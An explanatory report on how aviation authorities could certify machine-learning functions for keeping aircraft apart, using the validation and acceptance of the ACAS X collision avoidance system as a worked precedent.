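# Certifying machine-learning systems that keep aircraft apart: missing standards and the use of simulation

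## How aircraft are kept apart and what certification asks for

Pilots, air traffic controllers and onboard equipment share the work of keeping aircraft from colliding. The software that helps them has mostly followed rules written by engineers or, in the newest airborne systems, looked up advice in a table that engineers computed in advance. Researchers and manufacturers now also build learned functions, whose behaviour comes from fitting them to data or to simulated experience. Such a function might spot a glider in a camera image, tell a drone to climb, or suggest to a controller which of two airliners to turn. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union, must approve a learned function before it enters service. Neither agency yet has a complete set of standards for doing so. No standard for how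 to build a learned function is finished, and some of these functions also lack a finished standard for how well they must perform.

### Three layers of protection

The usual description of how aircraft are kept apart comes from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, which presented it at a conference in 2003. ICAO defines a conflict as any situation in which an aircraft may come closer to a hazard than the applicable minimum distance. Three layers deal with conflicts: strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance.

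Strategic conflict management is planning, and most of it happens before departure. Airspace designers lay out routes and levels so that streams of traffic stay apart. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review by Katz, Moss and colleagues at Stanford University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, gives the example of eastbound aircraft flying at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. Flow managers hold flights back when a region would otherwise receive more traffic than its controllers can handle.

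Separation provision, or separation for short, handles the conflicts that remain after planning, and it works minutes ahead. A controller provides it for flights under instrument flight rules, which airliners normally use. Suppose two airliners are converging at the same level. The controller projects both tracks, perhaps with a detection tool that predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, and finds that the aircraft will pass too close. The controller then chooses a remedy, such as a turn for one of them, and checks that the new track creates no new conflict. Finally, the controller radios the instruction and watches until the two aircraft have passed. A learned separation service would take over some or all of these steps.

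Under visual flight rules, pilots can separate themselves by looking out of the window and staying "well clear" of each other. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, a NASA report by Wing, Lacher and colleagues (2025), describes this criterion as a subjective assessment. Controllers are responsible for maintaining numerical minimum separations. In either case, ICAO requires everyone to know beforehand who the "separator" is, the person or organisation responsible for keeping a given aircraft away from a given hazard. The role can pass to somebody else during a flight, but it must always be filled and clearly assigned.

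Collision avoidance takes over when separation has failed, in roughly the last minute before a possible collision. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and works independently of the ground. According to the *ACAS Safety Letter* (2002) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, TCAS warns the crew of traffic between 20 and 48 seconds before the closest point of approach. It issues a resolution advisory, which tells the crew how to climb, descend or otherwise adjust their vertical speed, between 15 and 35 seconds before that point. Pilots give a resolution advisory priority over the controller's instructions, and the controller stops giving an aircraft separation instructions after learning that its crew is following an advisory. In 2002, a crew over Überlingen, Germany,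 followed the controller's instruction instead of a conflicting TCAS advisory, and their aircraft collided with another.

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) also includes a controller's last-minute intervention, which a ground-based alarm may prompt, in the collision avoidance layer. But ICAO does not let collision avoidance systems count towards the level of safety required of separation. The developer of a machine-learning separation service therefore cannot excuse missed conflicts by pointing out that both aircraft carry TCAS.

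Drones have no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft, so detect-and-avoid equipment uses sensors and software instead. Wing and colleagues place this equipment at the short end of the time scale. It works from the present position and motion of nearby aircraft, not their planned routes, and covers close-range separation as well as collision avoidance. At the long end, operators of small drones have begun to use automated services that compare the blocks of airspace they plan to fly in, so they can resolve overlaps, often before take-off. Between these two time scales, controllers weigh both the positions and the plans of several aircraft, and this work still lacks automation of its own.

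### Near misses and the risk ratio

Collisions are too rare to use as a test measure. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours. Engineers therefore count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other at the same moment. Two aircraft that pass 300 ft apart horizontally and 150 ft apart vertically do not count as an NMAC, because their vertical separation is more than 100 ft.

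Because the distances are fixed, a simulation can treat each aircraft as a point and ignore the shape of its wings. But an NMAC is only a proxy for a collision. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs would be an actual collision. The distances also reflect the size of crewed aircraft. Researchers have proposed smaller ones for small drones, so two drone studies that both report "NMACs" may have used different definitions.

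A loss of well clear is a breach of the larger buffer that aircraft should keep from each other. Pilots can judge the size of that buffer for themselves, but designers of detect-and-avoid systems have to define it numerically, in distance, time or both. A loss of well clear happens before an NMAC and is much more common, because most end with the aircraft passing at an uncomfortable but harmless distance. Counting these losses shows whether a system kept aircraft properly apart, which is a stricter test than whether it prevented near-collisions (NMACs).

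To judge a system, engineers compare what happens with it and without it in the same encounters:

risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with the system ÷ probability of an NMAC without it

If a set of simulated encounters produces 20 NMACs without the system and 4 with it, the risk ratio is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2. A lower ratio is safer, and a ratio above 1 means that the system causes more NMACs than it prevents. Katz and colleagues cite modelling in which TCAS cuts collision risk by a factor of about 8 (a ratio of roughly 0.13) when one of the two aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 (roughly 0.016) when both carry it and both crews respond. Much of the benefit evidently depends on the other aircraft's equipment and how its pilots respond.

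The ratio does not distinguish between events the system failed to prevent and events it caused. The 4 remaining events might all belong to the original 20, or 3 might, while the fourth is an encounter that would have ended safely if the system had not ordered a manoeuvre. Both cases give 0.2, but a pilot would see them very differently. The ratio also does not count needless alarms, so a system that orders a climb at the slightest sign of risk may score well until crews stop trusting it. Evaluators therefore also measure how often a system alerts when there is no danger, reverses its own advice, or sends one aircraft through the other's altitude.

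### What an authority checks

Certification, in the broad sense, is the process by which an authority determines that equipment is safe for its intended use. It starts with the harm a failure could cause. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers consider what would happen if each function stopped working, or kept working but gave wrong answers. The second case is often worse, because a crew can see that a collision avoidance display is blank and look out of the window, whereas a false "descend" instruction may send them into another aircraft.

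The severity of a failure's worst effect sets the development assurance level. Level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic, B where it could be hazardous, C where it could have major effects, D where the effects would be minor and E where there would be no effect on safety. Ground systems for air traffic control have comparable scales. The level determines how much the developer must document, how thoroughly the function must be tested and how independent the testers must be, but not how accurate the function must be.

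An assurance standard lists the tasks that an assurance level requires. DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA publishes and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues as ED-12C, covers the development of airborne software, from written requirements through code to tests. ARP4754, from the engineering society SAE International, covers the development of the aircraft and its systems as a whole, including how requirements and assurance levels are passed down to individual pieces of software and hardware.

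Neither document gives a figure for how well a collision avoidance system should avoid collisions. Performance requirements are set in minimum operational performance standards, which RTCA and EUROCAE also write, in committees of regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and pilots' and controllers' unions. Each standard describes the equipment's purpose, the environment it will work in, the performance it must reach and the tests that show whether it does. The FAA then issues a technical standard order, which requires manufacturers to meet the performance standard, usually with some changes. The manufacturer still needs separate approval to install the equipment in a particular type of aircraft.

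An applicant needs both kinds of standard because each catches errors that the other misses. Software can comply fully with DO-178C and still warn the crew five seconds too late if its requirements specified that timing. A prototype with a very low risk ratio may contain a fault that no simulated encounter triggered.

### Why learned functions fit badly

DO-178C suits software like TCAS. As Katz and colleagues describe it, the core TCAS logic extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines and issues an advisory if the time to closest approach and the expected miss distance both fall below set thresholds. An engineer can write that as a requirement, and a programmer can implement it in a few lines of code. A tester can then try values on either side of each threshold, and a reviewer can trace any line of code to its requirement.

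A neural network consists of a large number of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match the examples well enough. People cannot interpret individual weights, so nobody can show a reviewer which of them carry out a given requirement. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, traces most of the difficulty of certifying these networks to this problem. Much of the requirement is also not written down. In practice, "detect other aircraft" means whatever the training images taught the network to detect. If those images contained no gliders against snow, no document or line of code will show the gap.

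Structural coverage, one of the main tools for testing ordinary software, is also uninformative for neural networks. It measures the share of the code that the tests have run. If no test reaches a branch, either the tests are incomplete or the code has no purpose. In a neural network, practically every neuron takes part in every calculation. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore produce 100 per cent coverage, without showing whether the testing is adequate. They also warn that a network's outputs can shift slightly when developers convert it from the powerful computers used for training to the much smaller ones on the aircraft.

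A trained network that no longer changes can give the same output every time it receives the same input. Bezzecchi and colleagues are therefore right, for such networks, to reject the common description of learned software as non-deterministic. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European working group on artificial intelligence, uses that description. The main difficulty is that nobody can tell from reading the design what the network will do with an input unlike those it was trained on.

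The first agreed statement of these problems came from a joint committee that SAE International and EUROCAE created in 2019, with members from industry, authorities and universities. The committee published its conclusions in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), generally known as the statement of concerns. An industry research institute had reached similar conclusions a year earlier. The committee reviewed the existing standards for airborne and ground systems, software and hardware, and assessed whether a typical machine-learning development could comply with them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it found that those standards make no provision for specifications that take the form of data. The committee also worried that gaps in the training data would lead to unintended behaviour, which conventional tests are poor at finding, and that the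 conventional systems receiving a network's output would have to handle its statistical uncertainty.

The statement identified the problem and outlined what a new standard would need. The FAA and EASA have endorsed its concerns, but the standard meant to address them, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) is the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024. It still found uncertainty about how to certify such technology with confidence, including for collision avoidance.

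### Three kinds of learned function

How serious these problems are depends on what the function learned from and whether anyone can say what its output should have been.

A camera-based traffic detector can detect aircraft that TCAS cannot, such as gliders and ultralights that carry no transponder. Developers train a neural network on images in which the aircraft are marked, and the network then reports whether an aircraft is in view and where. Other software decides whether to manoeuvre. The network can miss an aircraft or report one that isn't there, and how often it does either depends on how the light, haze and background compare with those in the training images. No formula defines what an aircraft looks like from two miles away, so developers can check the detector only by testing it on more images.

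A neural network that imitates an existing advice table is much easier to check. ACAS X, the family of collision avoidance systems that is to succeed TCAS, keeps its advice in a large numeric table. For each combination of relative position, speeds and previous advice, the table holds a score for every available manoeuvre, and the system picks the manoeuvre with the best score. Researchers have trained networks to reproduce these scores using less memory. A reviewer can compare such a network with the original table, entry by entry. The network may still go wrong between entries, or near the boundary where the advice changes from "climb" to "descend". Mathematical tools can help check its behaviour there. Katz and colleagues give the example of checking that, when both aircraft are in level flight and the intruder is below, the network always advises an upward manoeuvre.

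A separation policy from reinforcement learning has neither marked examples nor a table behind it. Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications*, set out how the method works. A software agent, which might control one simulated aircraft, observes the state of the traffic, takes an action such as a turn and receives a numerical reward. Over many simulated flights, training adjusts the policy, the rule that links states to actions, so as to raise the expected value of

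r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A designer might subtract a large amount for a loss of separation and a small one for every turn.

The right behaviour is then whatever earns the most reward in the simulator, and modest choices in the set-up can change it. With γ at 0.99 and one step per second, a penalty one minute ahead counts for 55 per cent of its full value, and a penalty ten minutes ahead for about 0.2 per cent. Training with these settings does little to encourage early action, although separation consists mostly of acting early. The simulator matters just as much, because if its pilots always comply at once, the policy is never trained with pilots who don't. Katz and colleagues say that deep reinforcement learning for collision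 avoidance is often brittle and needs careful tuning, and Razzaghi and colleagues list certification among the gaps that the field has yet to close.

All three kinds of function lack a finished assurance standard, and performance standards cover some of them better than others. ACAS X has performance standards, so an applicant can hold a network that imitates its table to the same figures the table had to meet. The FAA has also issued technical standard orders for detect-and-avoid systems, which can include a camera detector, but someone still has to work out how far away and how reliably the camera must detect other aircraft for the whole system to comply.

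An applicant seeking to certify a learned separation policy would find nothing comparable. Wing and colleagues state that current regulations provide no basis for authorising an operator to rely on automation to separate its aircraft from others. The controllers' minima cannot serve as a performance standard on their own, because they set how far apart two aircraft must stay but not how often an automated service may fail to keep them that far apart. The authority also cannot just require the software to be as safe as a human controller because, according to Wing and colleagues, the collision risk that remains under human separation has not been quantified.

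## How ACAS X was validated and accepted

Regulators have accepted one system, ACAS X, whose advice on avoiding other aircraft comes from optimisation instead of written rules. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues described the approach in a 2010 report to the FAA, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*. RTCA accepted the resulting system more than eight years later.

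ACAS X closely resembles a learned function but is not quite one. Its developers wrote a probability model of how two aircraft move and set a penalty for each bad outcome, and a computer then calculated the best advice for every situation in the model. No network learned from examples or by trial and error, although MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a web page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, describes the method as machine learning.

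### TCAS and its limits

The United States made TCAS compulsory after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. The requirement now covers turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 seats or a maximum take-off weight above 15,000 kg. ICAO's threshold is lower, at more than 19 seats or 5,700 kg.

Once the straight-line projection shows that the crew needs a resolution advisory, TCAS selects one in two steps. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting after a five-second delay for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance at closest approach. Then it picks the weakest advisory in that direction that leaves enough distance. Katz and colleagues give an example in which the aircraft need 400 ft of vertical distance and the better direction is down. The options are to limit the climb to 500 ft per minute,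 stop climbing, descend at 1,500 ft per minute or descend at 2,500. TCAS advises a descent at 1,500 ft per minute, because the two weaker options leave less than 400 ft. Many other rules deal with complications, such as when to reverse an advisory or when the intruder's track is too uncertain to issue one.

These rules work well. In modelling, they reduce collision risk an estimated 8-fold when one aircraft is equipped and 62-fold when both are. Actual mid-air collisions have also become rarer. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) put the rate at one per 100 million jet flight hours, and today's rate is several times lower. According to a 2024 FAA presentation cited by The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the risk has fallen by 90 per cent since the TCAS mandate. Radar, transponders and procedures also improved, so TCAS accounts for only part of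 the drop.

The main complaint about TCAS was nuisance alerts. Its design reflects the aircraft and traffic densities of the 1990s. As traffic grew, crews received more unnecessary alerts, especially near busy airports, where pilots often keep their distance from other aircraft by eye. Engineers found this hard to fix because the rules interact. Katz and colleagues explain that changing a single parameter can affect both collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) adds that the logic does not easily accept new sources of surveillance data.

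TCAS can also perform badly when people do not respond as its logic assumes. The logic is built around a single expected course of events, in which the pilot complies after five seconds. Before the Überlingen collision of 2002, TCAS told the crew of a Tupolev Tu-154 to climb and the crew of a Boeing 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew instead followed the controller's instruction to descend, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died. Katz and colleagues count the design of the TCAS logic as one factor in the accident.

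### Turning an encounter into a table

The FAA began to support a replacement at the start of the 2010s. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains why collision avoidance is difficult. Noisy sensors make the aircraft's present positions uncertain, and differences between pilots make the aircraft's future positions uncertain. Engineers account for the uncertainty about future positions when they compute the ACAS X table, and the system accounts for the uncertainty about present positions when it uses the table in flight.

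The developers treated an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions under uncertainty. It consists of the possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the costs. For vertical advice, the state is

(h, ḣ₀, ḣ₁, a, τ)

where h is the difference in altitude, ḣ₀ and ḣ₁ are the vertical speeds of the equipped aircraft and the intruder, a is the previous advisory, and τ is the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. For horizontal advice, the state is

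(r, θ, ψ, v₀, v₁, a, τ)

where r is the distance to the intruder, θ its bearing, ψ the difference in heading, and v₀ and v₁ the two aircraft's speeds. Here τ is the time until they lose vertical separation.

Using τ, the time remaining, keeps the tables small. A climb affects only the vertical variables, so the vertical table can replace all the horizontal variables with τ. The saving is large because each variable multiplies the number of states the table must cover. If every variable took ten values, five variables would produce 100,000 states and seven would produce 10 million.

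The actions are the advisories. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16, plus "clear of conflict", which means that the pilot need do nothing. In the model, the intruder accelerates at random, with small accelerations more likely than large ones. The pilot's response time is also random, unlike the fixed five seconds in TCAS. A collision carries a very large penalty. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a smaller one, which discourages needless alerts. The state has to include the previous advisory so that reversals can be identified.

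A method called dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of closest approach. For each state s and action a, it computes

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here c is the immediate cost of the action, P is the probability that state s′ comes next, and V(s′) is the lowest Q of any action available in that state. The sum runs over all possible next states. Katz and colleagues describe the same calculation in terms of maximising rewards.

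An example with invented numbers shows one backward step. Suppose the equipped aircraft can only be level with the intruder or safely above it. Being level at closest approach carries a penalty of 1,000, and being above carries none. One step earlier, the system can either issue no advisory, with no penalty, or advise a climb, with a penalty of 10.

If the aircraft are level and the system gives no advice, there is an 80 per cent chance that they will still be level at closest approach. If it advises a climb, the chance is 30 per cent, because the pilot may respond late. If the equipped aircraft is already above, it has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending up level without advice and no chance if it climbs. The expected costs are:

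| State one step before closest approach | No advisory | Climb |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the intruder | 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 | 10 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 310 |
| Safely above it | 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

The best choice is to climb when level, with an expected cost of 310, and to do nothing when above, with an expected cost of 5. In the next backward step, these two figures replace 1,000 and 0. If the same probabilities apply, a climb from the level state has an expected cost of 10 + 0.3 × 310 + 0.7 × 5 = 106.5, while no advisory has an expected cost of 0.8 × 310 + 0.2 × 5 = 249. Advising a climb one step sooner reduces the expected cost from 310 to 106.5, so the calculation results in early action here, although nobody wrote a rule requiring it.

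The real computation repeats this for every state and every value of τ, and stores the result for each action. Some of the advice looks odd at first. Katz and colleagues plot a simplified policy with three actions, in which the best choice just before a collision is to give no advice, because neither a climb nor a descent can still prevent it. Earlier in the encounter, if the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be better to wait until it is clear whether the intruder will pass above or below. Specialists can study such plots and object to any advice they dislike.

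### Using the table in flight

In flight, the tracking software supplies a set of possible states, each with a probability. ACAS X looks up the value of every action in each possible state, interpolating between table entries where necessary, and averages each action's values, weighted by those probabilities. It then picks the action with the best average.

In the example above, let p be the probability that the aircraft are level. The expected cost is 800p + 5(1 − p) without an advisory and 310p + 10(1 − p) with a climb. At p = 2 per cent the costs are 20.9 and 16.0, so the system advises a climb even though the aircraft are probably safe. The break-even point is about 1 per cent, but it would be about 9 per cent if the designers had set the cost of an advisory at 50 instead of 10. People have to choose these costs, and their choice determines how many needless alerts the system gives in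 return for safety.

Some requirements do not fit into the table, so ACAS X adds further penalties during the lookup. It uses them to suppress descend advisories near the ground, for example, and to coordinate with other equipped aircraft. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb". The other aircraft then adds a large penalty to every action that would conflict with the message. TCAS follows the same procedure, so the two systems can work together. If there are several intruders, ACAS X picks the action whose worst outcome across all of them is least bad. The advice the pilot receives therefore depends on this logic as well as on the table, and evaluators have to test the two together.

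### Validation by simulation and flight

The developers needed far more close encounters than anyone had recorded, so they relied on encounter models. Researchers had built such models from radar data since the 1980s to test TCAS. Before work on ACAS X began, they extended the models with nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They searched the tracks for encounters, extracted variables such as altitude and speed, and fitted a probability distribution to those variables.

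The distribution has to preserve the links between variables. Aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, for example, so a model that drew altitude and speed separately would generate unrealistic traffic. The researchers used Bayesian networks, which represent how each variable depends on others. One network generates starting positions and speeds, and another generates the movement from one time step to the next.

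When controllers are in contact with both aircraft, their instructions tend to link the two flight paths, so "correlated" models generate the paths together. "Uncorrelated" models generate them independently, to represent aircraft that fly under visual rules without a controller coordinating them. Separate models cover small drones, air ambulance helicopters, gliders and balloons, among others. For new types of aircraft that have flown too little to provide data, the modellers rely on expert judgement.

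Engineers then simulated large numbers of encounters with and without the system. This takes enormous computing effort because near mid-air collisions are so rare. Estimating a probability of one in a billion directly would require simulating billions of encounters. MGHPCC reports billions of hours of simulated flight for ACAS X. Importance sampling reduces the number of encounters needed by generating dangerous ones more often than they really occur and giving each one less weight. If a type of encounter appears 100 times too often, each instance counts as one hundredth. Engineers can also construct worst cases by hand, or search for likely failures automatically with adaptive stress testing.

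Simulation also guided the design. For 15 months, the team alternated between measuring the system's performance and adjusting the logic, either by hand or with an automatic optimiser. Regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations had an interest in the balance between collision risk and unnecessary alerts. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) compares ACAS X with TCAS on several sets of encounters and reports that ACAS X was significantly better at avoiding reversed advice and manoeuvres that take one aircraft through the other's altitude.

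Engineers tuned ACAS X on simulated encounters for 15 months, so it ought to do well in more encounters of the same kind. Flight tests could show whether the simulations were realistic. In two major test campaigns for ACAS Xa, the version for large aeroplanes, the team flew 279 scripted encounters. They used the data to correct the simulation tools, found several performance problems and learned what pilots thought of the alerts. The flights could not measure collision risk, because the test aircraft had to stay safely apart.

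ACAS Xa then flew across the United States for nine months in an operational evaluation. Such evaluations mainly test whether ordinary airline pilots find the alerts acceptable when they use the system on unscripted flights. The evaluation showed that the team still had to adjust the tracking software and change the logic for traffic advisories, which warn of nearby aircraft without recommending a manoeuvre.

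### Acceptance by RTCA, the FAA and ICAO

RTCA's committee for collision avoidance, Special Committee 147, published recommendations for future systems in 2012. During the design work, the ACAS X team regularly reported its safety and alerting results to the RTCA and EUROCAE committees. The committees also discuss findings from other organisations, which often evaluate such systems independently. RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard for airborne collision avoidance on 20 September 2018. The current performance standard for ACAS Xa is DO-385A.

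The ACAS X standards supply the logic as code in the programming language Julia. A manufacturer loads the table and implements the lookup, which is much simpler than translating hundreds of interacting rules into software. The industry therefore had to agree on the table only once, and each manufacturer has to show only that its equipment reproduces the agreed behaviour. A company that trains its own network would also have to show that the behaviour is safe.

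The FAA issued technical standard order C219 for ACAS Xa and a closely related version, ACAS Xo. ICAO's standards for collision avoidance are consistent with those of RTCA and EUROCAE, and ICAO publishes procedures for pilots and controllers.

Authorities continue to monitor collision avoidance systems after they enter service. Both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message whenever they issue a resolution advisory, and the FAA and EUROCONTROL collect and analyse these messages. The ACAS X developers learned from years of TCAS data where TCAS was incompatible with the structure of the airspace, which helped them remove many unwanted alerts.

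### Where ACAS X stands in 2026

Airlines are still not using ACAS X. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reported in June that ACAS Xa had approval for European airspace but that no systems were in service. ACSS, a manufacturer of TCAS equipment, told the magazine that the rules will require ACAS Xa only on aeroplanes with a completely new type certificate. It therefore expects airlines to adopt ACAS Xa between 2035 and 2040, about two decades after RTCA accepted it. Other versions may enter service sooner:

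| Version | Intended aircraft | Advice | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Large aeroplanes | Vertical | Standard and FAA order published; not in service |
| ACAS Xo | Aeroplanes with ACAS Xa in special operations, such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways | Vertical | Same FAA order as ACAS Xa |
| ACAS Xu | Larger uncrewed aircraft | Vertical and horizontal | Standard published; ACSS plans to certify equipment in 2027 |
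| ACAS sXu | Small drones | Vertical and horizontal | Standard published |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and air taxis | Vertical and horizontal | Standard in preparation; ACSS plans to certify equipment around 2029 |

ACAS Xu goes slightly beyond collision avoidance. It also alerts the remote pilot, or the aircraft's automation, to remain well clear of other traffic, according to *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022). That makes it the nearest precedent for a separation function, although it only works at short range.

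A collision near Washington on 29 January 2025 made the slow introduction of ACAS X a political issue. An American Airlines regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) presents the analysis of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States. TCAS gave the jet's crew a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision, when the jet was at about 450 ft. The airline's pilots are not allowed to manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone.

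The jet's TCAS issued no resolution advisory after its traffic advisory. Wagner (2026) told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that TCAS suppresses resolution advisories below 900 ft during a descent and had worked as designed. The designers chose this limit to reduce nuisance alerts, and ACAS Xa has the same one. When investigators simulated the accident with ACAS Xa on the jet, the traffic advisory came 8 seconds earlier. When they also lowered the limit to 300 ft, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90 per cent. A developmental version of ACAS Xr on the helicopter reduced the risk by more than 50 per cent, with no change to the jet's TCAS.

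These simulations start from a single accident and do not show how many extra alerts a lower limit would cause on ordinary approaches, where pilots are busy and close to the ground. The NTSB (2026) therefore asked the FAA, in a letter of 17 February, to study whether it could lower the limit safely. It also asked the FAA to require ACAS X on all aircraft that must carry TCAS, both newly built and existing, and to require ACAS Xr on helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports once the ACAS Xr standard is published. The Air Current notes that the NTSB had never before recommended making ACAS X mandatory.

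Congress has concentrated on ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions that other aircraft broadcast but does not recommend a manoeuvre. The House bill referred ACAS X to a rulemaking committee, a step the NTSB said would not fully implement its recommendations, and the Senate bill asked the FAA for an action plan. On 17 November, Funk's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026) reported that negotiators had settled the ADS-B In rules for civilian aircraft but not for military ones. On 7 December, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) announced a final agreement to require ADS-B In on both.

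### What a learned function would lack

The ACAS X table is fixed and finite, and other engineers can reproduce it. Two teams that apply dynamic programming to the same model and costs should get the same table, so critics can dispute the developers' written assumptions. A computer can also check every entry. This advantage is limited, because nobody reads the whole table and much of the confidence in ACAS X comes from simulation. But a policy from deep reinforcement learning gives reviewers much less to inspect, and retraining it from different random starting weights will usually produce a different network. If a network is trained to imitate the table, reviewers can at least compare the two.

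Encounter models gave everyone the same traffic on which to judge ACAS X. They typically generate two aircraft that are already close together, whereas a separation policy has to manage many aircraft over several minutes. The correlated models are also built from radar tracks that record what happened after controllers had intervened, and they deliberately reproduce the effects of those interventions. If a learned service replaces the controller, it will face the conflicts that the controller would have resolved. Many of these never appear in the tracks, so someone would have to model them. A camera-based detector would also need images, and encounter models generate only flight paths.

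The committees could use TCAS as a benchmark, comparing both systems in the same encounters to check whether ACAS X was safer and alerted less often. This is easier than agreeing from scratch how much risk is acceptable. The same benchmark can be used for a network that replaces the ACAS X table, but there is none for a learned separation policy because the collision risk under human controllers is still unknown.

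ACAS X also had a committee already in place that could settle the trade-off between safety and unwanted alerts. The joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee on artificial intelligence will not settle that trade-off for a learned separation service, because it is drafting an assurance standard, not a performance standard.

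## Classifying the function and finding the rules that apply

The standards that a learned function must meet depend on what it produces, who acts on its output, and how much harm a wrong or missing output could cause, so an applicant has to establish these first. For example, a program that predicts that two aircraft will pass too close and proposes a turn for one of them could run in an airliner's avionics, on a controller's workstation or in a service that coordinates delivery drones. Different rules would apply in each place, and the developer might have to work to a different level of rigour.

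### From hazard to assurance level

For a large aeroplane, engineers call a failure catastrophic if it would cause multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft. A hazardous failure would greatly reduce safety margins, or seriously injure or kill a small number of people on board. Under FAA and EASA guidance, a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, a hazardous one less than once in 10 million and a major one less than once in 100,000.

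Engineers can estimate such figures for a pump because pumps wear out at a measurable rate. Software failures come from design errors rather than from wear. These errors are present from the first day and cause a failure whenever an input triggers them. Authorities therefore rely on the development assurance level for software and do not ask developers to prove a failure rate.

For collision avoidance logic, the failure that matters most is a wrong resolution advisory, because the crew will probably obey it within seconds. A misleading advisory is usually classified as hazardous, because it leads to a collision only if another aircraft is exactly in the way, and most encounters leave some room. Manufacturers therefore develop TCAS II software to level B, although the worst result, a collision, would suggest level A.

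A neural network that replaced the ACAS X table in the same equipment should get the same classification, because severity depends on what the crew does with the advice, not on how the software produced it. DO-178C sets 69 objectives at level B, and someone other than the developer must verify that 18 of them are met. The tests must also cover every statement and every decision in the code.

A separation function needs its own hazard assessment, and the result can change with how people use the function. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller is separating 12 aircraft and the software only suggests turns. If the software stops, the controller carries on with somewhat more work, which is a nuisance. Now suppose that the same algorithm separates 40 aircraft while one person supervises. If it stops, the first conflicts may arrive before anybody can form a mental picture of all 40,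 so the failure could be hazardous or worse.

For ground software, RTCA's DO-278A, the counterpart of DO-178C for air traffic systems, sets six assurance levels, from AL1 (strictest) to AL6. The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs US air traffic control, also follows the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026). Under the manual, staff rate each hazard for severity and likelihood and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

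### Who acts on the output

EASA grades AI systems by how they share work with people. EASA (2026) described four levels in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations for the case of separation:

| EASA level | Role of the AI system | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorts recorded radar tracks for later study |
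| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Suggests a turn, which the controller accepts or rejects |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Sends the turn to the aircraft while the controller watches and can cancel it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Resolves conflicts between drones with nobody watching each one |

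These levels describe how much a human is involved, not how severe a failure would be. A learned replacement for TCAS would probably be at level 1, because the pilot flies the manoeuvre, and so would a program that advises an airline to delay a departure by ten minutes. But the pilot has a few seconds to respond and is trained to comply, while the airline has an hour and can consult someone. An applicant therefore needs to determine both the AI level and the severity of a failure.

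EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal situations as well as normal ones. It also proposes that approved organisations qualify an AI tool to a level that matches the risk if people rely on its output in a safety-related activity without fully and independently verifying it. A tool may need no qualification if somebody does verify its output this way.

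The same reasoning applies to the program that proposes turns. A conventional program could project each proposed turn against all known traffic and block any that would create a new conflict, so less would depend on the learned part. But if the learned part failed to detect an existing conflict, there would be no proposed turn to check. To cover that case, the conventional program would also have to detect conflicts, and the applicant would have to show that it does so reliably.

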